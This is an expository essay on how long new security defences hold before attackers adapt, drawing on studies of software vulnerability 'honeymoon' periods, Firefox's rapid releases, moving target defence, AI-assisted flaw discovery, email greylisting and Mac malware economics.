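# How long new defences hold before attackers adapt to them

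## What it means for a defence to be strong because it is new

Attackers adapt to spam filters, malware detectors and the safeguards on language models, so how strong such a defence looks depends partly on when it is measured. Soon after a defence is released, most attackers are still using methods built for older ones, and many of those methods fail. Later, some attackers study the new defence and find ways past it.

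Suppose a company installs a new filter on its incoming messages and tests it on 100 known attacks. The filter stops 95. Some months later, attackers who have studied the filter rewrite the same 100 attacks, keeping their aims, and the unchanged filter stops only 20. The drop of 75 percentage points is the filter's *novelty advantage*, the part of a defence's measured protection that exists only because attackers have not yet adapted to it. This figure is a minimum, because attackers who study the filter further may get some of the remaining 20 attacks past it.

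The company's first test used *static attacks*, which their makers had fixed before they knew of the filter and which ran against it unchanged. The rewritten messages were *adaptive attacks*: an attacker designs or tunes an adaptive attack with knowledge of the particular defence, or with feedback from it. Between the two tests the *attack success rate* rose from 5 to 80 per cent. That rate is the share of attempts, or else of targeted tasks, on which an attack achieves its goal, and it matters a good deal which of the two a tester reports. An attacker who can send twenty messages towards a single goal, each with an independent 5 per cent chance, gets at least one through about 64 per cent of the time. (Real attempts are seldom independent, since a filter that stops one message will probably stop its near copies.)

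Neither figure means much without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The maker of a malware detector, for instance, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless ones that set off the alarm. The attacker's knowledge can range from "white-box" access to the complete model and its parameters, to "black-box" access, which only allows sending inputs and observing some of the output. To measure a novelty advantage, a tester has to keep the threat model fixed except for what the attackers have learned about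 the defence. If the attackers in the example had also obtained an administrator's password, part of the fall from 95 to 20 would be due to the password.

Attackers can adapt before an attack or during it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack "adapted" if its maker knew the defence and configured the attack to get round it, and "self-adaptive" if it also changes its settings and evasive moves as it runs, according to how the target responds. An attacker who reads that the company's filter ignores pictures, and so puts the text in a picture, has made an adapted attack. A program that sends a message, records whether it bounced, changes the wording and tries again is self-adaptive.

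The distinction matters to defenders because a self-adaptive attack needs feedback, and they can withhold some of it. How much this helps is less clear. In experiments on image classifiers, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues evaded a detector of suspiciously similar queries without the rejection signal that an earlier attack had relied on. An evaluation that uses only fixed attacks, even ones adapted to the defence, may therefore still overstate the defence's strength.

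### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A defence with no new inventions can still be new to attackers if its *deployment configuration* is new. This is how its owner has arranged the protective parts around a system in use: the filters, prompts (standing instructions to a language model), protocols, platforms and update schedule. Attackers build their tools for configurations they have already encountered, and a tool that depends on one detail stops working when the owner changes that detail.

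Suppose attackers used to beat the company's filter by replacing letters in forbidden words with look-alike symbols, and the company's new defence is the same filter with an ordinary spelling corrector in front. The old attacks fail at once, so a test made up of them shows a large gain. But the corrector blocks only one way of exploiting the filter's weakness, which is that it checks words rather than meaning. Attackers can still get through by paraphrasing.

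Kerckhoffs made this point in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*, a treatise on military ciphers. He noted that one can vary a simple substitution cipher endlessly by replacing letters with numbers, algebraic signs or astronomical symbols. To the codebreaker, all these variants are a single system. One of the signs always stands for E, and about one letter in five in French is an E, so the codebreaker looks for the most common sign and uses it to work out the others.

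Many machine-learning attacks on image classifiers (programs that label pictures) calculate which tiny change to the pixels would push the classifier furthest towards a wrong label. A defence can distort that calculation so that the attack fails, even though pictures that would fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the defence can still work out which change to make by sending queries and recording the labels, or by doing the calculation with a different measure of error. Carlini and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so those attacks have a good chance of doing badly against a new defence whether or not it is any better.

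### Secrecy, rarity and unfamiliarity

At least three things can keep a defence unbroken even if it isn't hard to break. Attackers may not know how it works (secrecy), they may gain too little from breaking it (rarity), or they may not have spent the effort yet (unfamiliarity).

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, by the legal scholar Peter Swire (2001), compares a hidden defence to a pit covered by leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in. A trespasser who gets past the pit will step round it next time, and one who falls in may still manage to warn friends. The value of a hidden defence therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each try and tell one another what they learned. Each attack on a stone castle takes a lot of resources, but an attacker can ruin copy after copy of mass-market software with very little effort and post the result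 for everyone else. A defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, so that each attack again resembles a first one. Some hidden defences are also harder to discover than others. An intruder who falls into a pit has found it, but can walk past a concealed camera many times and learn nothing. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) accordingly treats secrecy as more useful to armies than to the makers of firewalls, whose products attackers can probe easily and often.

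Rarity protects a defence by making attacks on it unprofitable. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, starts from the fact that an attacker who wants money must gain more on average than the attacks cost, counting the failures and the search for victims. That search can be the larger problem. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in twenty attempts, they must find an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Many attacks that would work technically never happen for this reason. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example that knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

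The protection that comes from being rare can disappear even if the defence and what attackers know about it stay the same, because it depends on how much an attack costs and earns. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes this argument about software with perhaps a few hundred downloads. Such programs are less well protected than popular ones, but attackers have mostly left them alone because attacking so few users would not repay the work. Language models that find flaws cheaply could make these programs worth attacking.

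Unfamiliarity is a different source of strength, because the attack would be profitable and the necessary information may be public, but attackers have not yet done the work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe attackers who must pay a large sum up front to develop a new exploit (a working method of using a flaw) but very little to keep an old one going. Such attackers do better to wait until the old exploit stops bringing in enough, for instance because most owners have repaired the flaw. The model predicts that mass attackers will be slow to take up new flaws, will prefer the easy ones and will tend to use only one per software version. Records of two million attack signatures from the security firm Symantec matched these predictions. Earlier work that they cite had found attacks on the web concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws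 in public databases, although information on all of them was public. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, likewise found that how fast people discover a program's flaws depends far more on circumstances outside the program than on its quality.

Secrecy, rarity and unfamiliarity look alike to a defender, who sees no successful attacks in any of the three cases. Secrecy ends when the design is published or leaked. Rarity ends when the prize grows or the attack gets easier, and unfamiliarity ends when someone works out how to attack the defence. Rarity has no necessary connection with newness, since an obscure system can be too unrewarding to attack for decades. It is included here because a test with static attacks measures that protection as if it were the defence's own strength.

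### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers long ago settled on a stricter standard, that a defence must hold against an opponent who knows its design. Petitcolas (2023) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that the security of a cipher system must depend only on the choice of its keys, and that its users should consider everything else, including the algorithm, public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this principle to "the enemy knows the system".

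The principle comes from the second of six requirements that the Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs set for military ciphers. A system must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant that of the system's material part, such as its tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army that gives these to many officers risks losing them in every engagement. The key is different because correspondents can memorise it and, under the third requirement, change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about changing the key.

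Carlini and colleagues say that anyone evaluating a machine learning defence should assume the attacker knows it completely, apart from some small secret that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify as such a secret, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

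The principle is a rule about what a designer may rely on. A secret design may still give protection in the meantime, and a public design may still be weak. A defence that has been published in full but never seriously attacked is no longer secret, but it is still unfamiliar to attackers. This is presumably why Carlini and colleagues ask the makers of a defence not only to disclose it but also to try as hard as they can to break it. If they fail, they have evidence that the defence is secure but not proof, because this kind of security means that *no* attack within the threat model succeeds.

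Kerckhoffs was more careful about temporary protection than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests. He distinguished a cipher for a brief exchange between a few individuals, for which he thought many ingenious schemes would do, from one that had to serve an army indefinitely. He also discussed an objection from officers of his day, who said that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and that the key can always be changed.

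He replied that the argument looks sound but is false. Some messages matter for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy has worked out a key, they can also read every later message in that key on arrival, so the hours of work delay them only once. He thought the ability to change keys was essential but the advantage deceptive, because nobody can count on keys being changed in the confusion of a long campaign. Researchers still disagree about whether temporary protection should count in a defence's favour. But the questions in his reply apply about as well to a message filter as to a cipher, and the last of them, whether the defender can count on replacing what was broken, stays open until the defender can say how soon a replacement would be ready.

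### Half-life, and two ways of counting it

The *half-life* of a class of defences measures how long temporary protection lasts. It is the time, or the amount of effort, attackers take to break half of the comparable defences in the class. A half-life can be observed only for a group, because a single filter has either failed on some date or not failed yet. The term comes from radioactive decay, but a radioactive substance loses half of what remains in every further half-life, and defences may not. The formulas for estimating survival deal with that difficulty.

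How long a defence holds can be measured in *calendar time* or in *attacker effort*. Calendar time is what a system's owner experiences, and it is easy to record. Attacker effort is the hours, queries or money that attackers have spent on the defence. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) approaches the problem from reliability engineering, which predicts how long a machine will run before it fails, and concludes that time is rarely the right variable for deliberate breaches. A machine can break down whenever it is in use, but even a weak system can go without a breach indefinitely if nobody attacks it. If two filters have each held for a year, one against ten hours of attack and the other against five thousand, their calendar records are identical, but only the second filter's record is much evidence of its strength.

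Effort is harder to measure than time, and it does not convert neatly to hours. Littlewood and colleagues include money, the attacker's skill and experience, whatever the attacker learned beforehand on a different system, and even the size of a bribe, though paying one takes almost no time. An owner will still want the answer in months, which requires estimating both how much effort a breach takes and how quickly attackers will spend it. The second estimate is less reliable because it depends on who the attackers are and what else they could be attacking. A half-life of two years, measured while hardly anyone was interested, can shrink to weeks once more attackers take an interest, even though the defence is as hard to break as before.

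## New software releases and the delay before the first known vulnerability

Ordinary software is good for measuring how long unfamiliarity lasts, because public records show when each version came out and when people reported flaws in it. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owner has not allowed, such as running the attacker's own code. Clark and colleagues measured the time from a version's release to its first publicly reported vulnerability, which they called the *honeymoon period*.

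Their data covered 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including Windows, the Firefox browser and PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. They matched the release dates against more than 30,000 vulnerabilities, all with a demonstrated exploit, that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. The honeymoon period had a median of 110 days, but it ranged from one day to over three years. Some of that spread must come from differences between the programs, since a popular and badly written one will attract reports sooner than an obscure and careful one. Clark and colleagues therefore also compared each version with itself:

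honeymoon ratio = (time from release to first vulnerability) ÷ (time from first to second vulnerability)

A release has a positive honeymoon when the time to its first vulnerability report is longer than the time from the first report to the second. If the first report comes 90 days after release and the second 30 days later, the ratio of the two times is 3. Clark and colleagues found a positive honeymoon in 62 per cent of releases (431 of 700), with the yearly share varying between 49 and 71 per cent. The median ratio was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases alone. If reports arrived at a steady rate, about half of releases would have a positive honeymoon, so the tendency is clear but has many exceptions.

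### Why the easy flaws did not come first

In the honeymoon data, the wait for the first vulnerability was typically longer than the wait for the second, which tended to be longer than the wait for the third. Software engineers had good reason to expect the opposite, because studies of ordinary defects have repeatedly found that reports slow down after release. Users quickly run into the most obvious bugs and report them, the maker repairs them, and the bugs that remain are harder to trigger. If vulnerabilities are simply the defects that attackers can use, a new version should be most dangerous in its first weeks, and the wait for each further vulnerability should grow.

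Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software. An attacker has to learn how a program works before finding a way to abuse it, whereas a user can stumble on an ordinary bug without that knowledge. Their main evidence comes from reused code. Developers seldom write a new version from scratch, and any flaw in the code they carry over is also present in older versions. In the data, 77 per cent of first vulnerabilities also affected at least one earlier version. These flaws are unlikely to have been easy to find, because nobody had reported them while the earlier version was current.

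The median honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in inherited code. This fits the idea that attackers work through familiar code faster. Engineers usually recommend reusing code because it has proved reliable in use, but Clark and colleagues conclude that reuse also gives attackers code they have already studied.

| Releases | Median days to first vulnerability | Median honeymoon ratio | First vulnerabilities also present in earlier versions | Median days if already-public flaws count |
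|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 1.54 | 77% | 83 |
| Open source | 115 | 1.23 | 83% | 89 |
| Closed source | 98 | 1.48 | 59% | 60 |

Although anyone can read the code of open-source programs, their honeymoons were 17 days longer than those of closed-source programs. Their ratio was lower, however. Clark and colleagues take this to mean that attackers need longer to find the first flaw in open-source software and then speed up less. But the figures are inconsistent. The 508 open-source and 171 closed-source releases add up to 679, not 700, and the overall ratio of 1.54 is higher than the ratio of either group. The 21 missing releases are unlikely to have raised the median by themselves, so the exact ratio is less reliable than its direction.

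The last column of the table matters more. In about a fifth of cases, the new version came out with a flaw that was already public, because the maker had reused old code without fixing it. Windows 7, for example, was vulnerable on its release day to several viruses written for Windows XP. The headline figures exclude such flaws. Including them lowers the median to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the typical release has no honeymoon by the definition above. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how long attackers take to discover something new, but a buyer who wants to know how safe the program is on its first day should count them, since an attacker can use an old exploit immediately.

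### Few users, late reports and batches

A new version also has few users at first, so the honeymoon may be due to its small user base rather than to what attackers know. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes a dispute on this point. Gopalakrishna and Spafford had suggested that a program needs a "critical mass" of users before people discover its bugs. Ozment replied that this wrongly assumes that a fixed share of users look for vulnerabilities.

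Inherited flaws also count against the explanation that honeymoons occur because new releases have few users. Someone who finds a flaw in code that two versions share can use it against the users of both, so it matters little that the newer version has few users. Yet 62 per cent of releases whose first vulnerability was inherited still had a positive honeymoon. For flaws in new code, a small number of users may still be a cause, which would also help explain why those honeymoons are longer.

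Late reporting is harder to dismiss. The databases record when a flaw became public, but its discoverer may have known about it for months. Suppose someone finds the first flaw 60 days after release and the second 60 days later, and each takes 50 days to become public. The two intervals are equal, so the true ratio is 1. But the reports appear on days 110 and 170, so the recorded ratio is 110 ÷ 60, or about 1.8. A constant delay lengthens the first interval but not the second, which is enough to make a honeymoon appear in the data when there wasn't one. The databases also omit flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

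The choice of data may bias the result in either direction. All 38 programs were popular, so the findings may not hold for obscure ones. The ratio can't be calculated for a version with fewer than two reported vulnerabilities, and if such versions were left out of the sample, the true honeymoons are longer than the published ones.

Makers also tend to announce flaws in batches. Suppose a maker announces two flaws in its shared code on the same day, once every 100 days. A version released at a random moment waits 50 days on average for its first report and gets its second on the same day. Every release then has a positive honeymoon, even though nobody has had to learn anything about it. Batches would also explain why inherited flaws show honeymoons, which is hard to explain by familiarity because attackers had already had years to study that code. Calculating the same ratio from random dates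 instead of release dates would be a simple check, but Clark and colleagues report no such comparison. Batches do not so easily explain why the ratio is nearly twice as high for new code.

Some evidence that attackers learn does not depend on databases. Jonsson and Olovsson had students attack a university computer system, recorded their breaches, and concluded that attackers go through a learning curve. Even if familiarity is the right explanation, it could work in more than one way. Clark and colleagues suggest that the second flaw may resemble the first, that the tools built to find the first may make the second easier to find, or that news of a first flaw draws other attackers to the program. The last of these requires no knowledge of the code. They left the choice between the three to later work.

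### Firefox and the six-week release

If attackers need time to learn a program, its maker might stay ahead of them by changing it faster than they can learn. Mozilla came close to trying this in June 2011, when it began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks, although its aim was to get new features to users sooner. For organisations that wanted stability, it also kept a slow edition, which received security fixes for about a year but no new features.

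Clark and colleagues used the two editions as a natural experiment. They examined versions 5 to 20 of the fast edition and compared versions 10 to 20 with the slow editions Mozilla maintained at the same time. Each fast release added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so about a tenth of the program changed every 42 days. Each repair to the slow edition added about 4,700 lines. If new code is more dangerous, the fast edition should have had many more known vulnerabilities than the slow one.

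The fast edition had 465 vulnerabilities and the slow edition had 420. All but 45 of the 465 affected both editions, so about 90 per cent were in older, shared code. Over the whole period, Clark and colleagues counted 617 vulnerabilities. About 16 per cent came from code that a fast release had introduced, and 41.5 per cent of those became public while that release was still current. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly 7 per cent of the total, while another of their counts, an average over versions, gives 3 per cent. On either figure, the newest tenth of the program accounted for less than a tenth of the known vulnerabilities during its first six weeks.

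One study concludes that frequent releases gave Firefox fresh honeymoons, the periods between a release and its first known vulnerability. This is more impressive because the code for each version was public for up to 18 weeks before release, so attackers could have started studying it early.

But six weeks is a short time to find a flaw and publish it. Mozilla withholds the details of unfixed vulnerabilities, and between versions it issues updates only for critical ones. A less serious flaw found in the third week could easily stay undisclosed until the next version arrived, and it would then count as a flaw in old code. Disclosures also rose after the change, from an average of 22 to 30 in each six-week period. The authors do not consider this a substantial increase, because the numbers varied widely and most of the flaws were in older code, but it is more than a third. The comparison is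 good evidence that rapid change did Firefox little harm, but weaker evidence that it protected Firefox.

The study also shows that adding new code to a program leaves most of it unchanged. Attackers who knew the older code could keep finding flaws in it, in both editions, however much Mozilla added. Their knowledge stops being useful only when developers remove or rewrite that code.

### Moving target defence

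Some defenders deliberately change their systems to make attackers' knowledge go out of date, a technique called *moving target defence*. They may vary the layout of a program in memory, the addresses on a network or the operating system that a computer runs. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the last of these, in which attackers who have an exploit for one operating system find the computer running another.

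*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated game of many rounds. The defender has five operating systems. Four are versions of Linux, and the fifth, FreeBSD, is quite different. In each round the defender activates one system, and the attacker puts one unit of work into an exploit for a system of their choice. An exploit takes about 25 units to complete. It always works on the system it was written for, and it works on other systems with a probability equal to the similarity of their code. For example, an exploit for Fedora has an 87 per cent chance of working on Gentoo, a closely related version of Linux, and about a 3 per cent chance of working on FreeBSD. The attacker earns nothing without succeeding in three rounds in a row, much as a real intruder may need time inside a system to copy its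 data.

Winterrose and colleagues tested two ways of switching between operating systems. One defender picked a system at random each round, never the same one twice in a row. The other rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in a fixed order, so that consecutive systems shared as little code as possible. The attackers learned by a process modelled on evolution. In each of 100 generations, thirty strategies played against the defender, and the more successful ones were more likely to pass on their features, with random changes, to the next generation.

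Attackers facing a defender that chose systems at random neglected FreeBSD, because three rounds often passed without it. They began to earn rewards at around round 40, when they could have two exploits. Attackers facing a fixed rotation invested heavily in a FreeBSD exploit, because FreeBSD came up within every three rounds. Their rewards began just before round 60 and rose sharply after round 75, by which time an attacker could have exploits for all three systems and the rotation no longer offered any protection.

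The better defence therefore depended on how long the game lasted. The fixed rotation held up better over 75 rounds, the two were about equal over 100, and random choice was better over 125. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether a defender should move randomly or aim for maximum difference, which may be partly because they considered conflicts of different lengths. The simulation is simple in that its defender never repairs a flaw or adds a sixth system, and its attackers never lose an exploit. Under those conditions, moving among a fixed set of systems delays the attackers by about as much work as it takes to learn the ones they need. To delay them longer, the defender has to introduce something they have not seen.

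### Faster attacks and AI-assisted discovery

Security firms now publish figures every few months on how quickly attackers move, but most measure from a later point than the honeymoon studies did. They count the time from *disclosure*, when a flaw becomes public, to the first known attack that uses it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median at 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Rapid7 found an average of three days in the third quarter of 2026, with 71 per cent of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). Mandiant estimated an average of minus seven days for 2025, which means that attackers typically struck before a repair was available (Positive Technologies, *M‑Trends 2026 report*, 2026).

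These figures differ mainly because the firms count different things. VulnCheck counts every flaw added to its list of exploited flaws during the half-year, including old ones that attackers have only just started using, which raise the median. Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly exploited. Mandiant's average can fall below zero only because it includes *zero-day* attacks, which begin before the maker knows of the flaw. Comparing the firms' figures therefore can't show a trend, and VulnCheck's own figures are mixed. Its median fell, but so did the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication, from 28.93 to 23.43 per cent.

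Google's researchers found clearer signs of acceleration. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that they counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-day attacks rose from 8 to 11 a month, but the researchers suggest that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. They think attackers may be using language models to work backwards from patches, which show where the flaws were. In one case, an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week.

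An attacker may not need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it was. This is a problem for open-source projects, which often discuss a flaw privately for a while before publishing the patch.

AI tools are also changing how many flaws people find. In the Google figures, monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record, set in June. Few of the flaws that AI finds have led to attacks so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck data in which attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws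 in general.

When searching for flaws takes less effort, people can find ones that have been in code for years, as happened with PHP in October 2026. On 21 October the PHP project issued emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They affected every version of PHP since 2012. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) credits the discovery to the security firms Calif and Wiz and to OpenAI, and audits using AI models played a large part in it.

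People had come close to finding these flaws before. Tolmo, who wrote *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, was an engineer on a 2024 audit of PHP that reported two problems in the same part of the code but classed one as a mere crash. In 2026 three teams independently turned that defect into a working attack within six weeks. The code had not changed in between, and Tolmo's explanation is that it had become much easier to examine. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) adds that work on a fix had stalled for months after the first signs in 2024. Human familiarity also helped, since the person who wrote Calif's account had long known about a similar PHP flaw from 2004.

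*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did. According to David, attempts to exploit them began before the patch came out. Both statements can be true, because the details had leaked the day before.

None of this measures the honeymoon directly. The time-to-exploit figures start at disclosure, so they can show that attackers have become quicker to use known flaws, but not that people find the first flaw in a new release any sooner. The PHP flaws had been in neglected code for about 14 years, so their discovery did not end the honeymoon of a new version. Honeymoons are still probably getting shorter. Most of the first vulnerabilities in the 2010 data were in reused code, which AI tools can now search cheaply, and the tools can start on new code the day it appears. The doubling of disclosures also suggests shorter honeymoons, though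 part of it may reflect a growing amount of software.

A shorter honeymoon would not necessarily mean more danger, because Clark and colleagues count any public report as the end of the honeymoon, including a friendly auditor's report of a flaw the maker has already fixed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck argued in July 2026 that frontier AI models were, for the time being, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Defenders gain from this only if owners install the fixes, and Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

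## Greylisting and the Mac: protection that depended on few people having it

Some defences last for years even though attackers know how to get past them. *The Next Step in the Spam Control War* (Harris, 2003) proposed one such defence, greylisting, as a way to block spam. Spammers can defeat it by sending each message again a little later, but in tests in 2015 it still stopped software that had sent more than two fifths of the world's spam the year before. Apple's Mac computers had similar protection in the 2000s, when criminals could have attacked them but earned more from Windows. In both cases, the protection probably lasted because too few people had it for attackers to gain much by adapting.

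### How greylisting works

A mail server can accept an incoming message, refuse it permanently, or reply with a temporary error, which asks the sender to try again later. Ordinary mail servers respond to a temporary error by keeping the message and retrying, often for several days. A greylisting server checks the network address of the sending machine, the sender's email address and the recipient's. If this combination is new, the server replies with a temporary error to every attempt until a set delay has passed. It then accepts the next retry, records the combination, and accepts later messages with the same combination immediately.

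The administrators' guide *Greylisting* lists Harris's original timings. The delay was one hour, and the server discarded a combination if no retry came within four hours. It kept an accepted combination for at least a month after the last message, so that it would not delay monthly bills each time.

The server never examines what the message says. Greylisting works only because much spam software does not retry a message that is temporarily refused. Kucherawy (2012) explains in *Email Greylisting*, a draft internet standard, that spammers care more about volume than reliability. A spammer with millions of addresses can move on to the next one.

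Harris had tested the method on a few mail servers, each with fewer than 100 users, and announced in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003) that it appeared to be over 97 per cent effective. The test involved only static attacks, since the spammers had never met greylisting. Harris also called the method resistant to adaptation in the announcement, but expected in the paper that spammers would eventually try to get round it. Harris argued that this would do them little good, because a spammer who waits and returns from the same network address gives other people time to report that address to a blacklist, a shared list of known spam sources.

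Readers who discussed the paper on the technology site Slashdot, under the heading *The Next Step in Fighting Spam* (2003), quoted the finding that a one-minute delay would have blocked over 99 per cent as much spam as the full hour. So nearly all the early success came from blocking spammers' software that never retried. The other 59 minutes would matter only once spammers adapted, and then only if the blacklists were fast enough.

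### What greylisting still stopped a decade later

OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting*, a talk from 2005, reports that mail sessions fell by 50 to 65 per cent at several early users' sites, the largest of which was the University of Alberta. Some users complained that their mail was broken because they had stopped receiving spam. The falls in sessions do not contradict Harris's 97 per cent, because the session counts include legitimate mail.

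Levine, who had used greylisting for close to a decade, later addressed the objection that spammers could easily have fixed their software by then. In CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works*, he published logs covering 10,616 network addresses that his server had greylisted. Of these, 35.8 per cent never retried and 31.5 per cent retried too soon, so about two thirds failed to get through. The share of spam messages blocked may differ, because a few busy machines can send a great deal of spam.

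The same logs gave little support to Harris's argument about blacklists. Few of the addresses were ever blacklisted, and those that were generally got listed hours or days later, well after any reasonable greylisting delay would have ended. Levine concluded that greylisting still worked almost entirely because spam software did not retry, so it offered little protection against spammers whose software did.

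Mail logs do not show which software sent the spam, so Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016) ran the software themselves in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They collected 11 malware samples from the families that sent 93 per cent of botnet spam in 2014. (A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely.) They infected a virtual Windows computer with each sample and redirected its spam to their own mail server.

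Pagani and colleagues also tested a simpler trick called *nolisting*. A domain can list several mail servers in order of priority, and a sender should try each in turn until one answers. With nolisting, the first server never answers and the second works normally. Legitimate mail arrives with hardly any delay, while software that tries only the first server fails to deliver. They scanned the internet twice, two months apart, and found that about 0.5 per cent of domains, or more than 130,000, appeared to use nolisting.

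| Malware family | Share of botnet spam, 2014 | Did greylisting stop it? | Did nolisting stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 46.9% | Yes | No |
| Kelihos | 36.3% | No | Yes |
| Darkmailer (two versions) | 9.8% | Yes | No |

Kelihos looks deliberately adapted to greylisting. It waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, the default delay in popular greylisting software, even when the test server's delay was only five seconds. It also kept retrying long enough to get past a six-hour delay. Cutwail skipped the first mail server and went straight to the last, as critics of nolisting had expected spammers to do. Darkmailer tried the servers in the proper order.

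Since botnets sent 76 per cent of the world's spam, greylisting alone would have stopped about 43 per cent of the total and nolisting alone about 28 per cent. Pagani and colleagues emphasise that one or the other stopped over 70 per cent. Their experiment could not have shown a higher figure, because that was all the spam these families sent. It is unknown whether either defence would have stopped the rest.

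Greylisting also delayed legitimate mail. A university department in Milan used a five-minute delay, and its records over four months show that only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, while some took more than fifty. Those records mix legitimate mail with spam, so the researchers also sent messages from ten webmail services to a server with a six-hour delay. AOL stopped retrying after about half an hour, and the Chinese service QQ stopped after less than three and a half hours.

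Few administrators would choose a six-hour delay. The retry times suggest that with a five-minute delay, nine of the ten services would have tried again within seven minutes of their first attempt, and the tenth, mail.ru, after nineteen. But five of the services sent the same message from more than one network address. The receiving server may treat a retry from a new address as coming from a new sender and restart the delay. Greylisting programs usually exempt the big webmail services for this reason.

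### Why so few spammers bothered to retry

Making a program send a message twice takes little skill, so Cutwail's developers had probably gone twelve years without doing it because the gain was too small. Suppose a tenth of all mailboxes use greylisting. A spammer who learns to retry reaches at most 11 per cent more mailboxes (10 ÷ 90), but has to keep track of every refused message and use capacity to send it again. A list with 11 per cent more addresses would achieve the same gain without any new code. If half of all mailboxes used greylisting, retrying would double the spammer's reach, which would be a much stronger reason to add it.

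This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows how common greylisting was. Pagani and colleagues point out that counting the servers that use it would require a valid email address on each one. It was certainly not obscure, though. *List of black and grey, and the sticky tarpit* reports that the operating system OpenBSD offered greylisting from May 2004 and later switched it on by default in its spam filter, and that spammers were still "very slow to adapt". Sochor, whom Pagani and colleagues cite, found no decline in greylisting's effectiveness from the beginning of 2007 to the end of 2008.

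The steady figures may have reassured administrators too much, since a long record of stable protection would not have warned them of a sudden drop. All the samples from one malware family behaved alike, so greylisting loses much of its value at once whenever a major family's developers change their code, rather than gradually as individual spammers learn about it. If Cutwail had copied the five-minute pause from Kelihos, the share of world spam that greylisting stopped in this test would have dropped from 43 per cent to about 7 per cent.

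### O'Donnell's threshold for the Mac

Mac owners benefited from a similar calculation by malware writers. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, asked why there was so little Mac malware and used game theory to predict when that would change. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. In his model, attackers choose between Macs and Windows PCs, aiming to infect as many machines as possible.

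Let *f* be the share of computers that are Macs, none of them with antivirus software, and let *d* be the share of attacks that antivirus software stops on PCs. An attack on Macs then succeeds on a share *f* of all computers. An attack on PCs succeeds on (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*), the PCs whose antivirus software misses it. Macs are the better target when

*f* > (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*), which is the same as *f* > (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

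If antivirus software stops 80 per cent of attacks (*d* = 0.8), attackers prefer Macs once Macs have more than one sixth of the market (0.2 ÷ 1.2). That threshold would be half the market if the software stopped nothing, and less than 5 per cent if it stopped 95 per cent of attacks. Better protection for PCs therefore makes Macs less safe.

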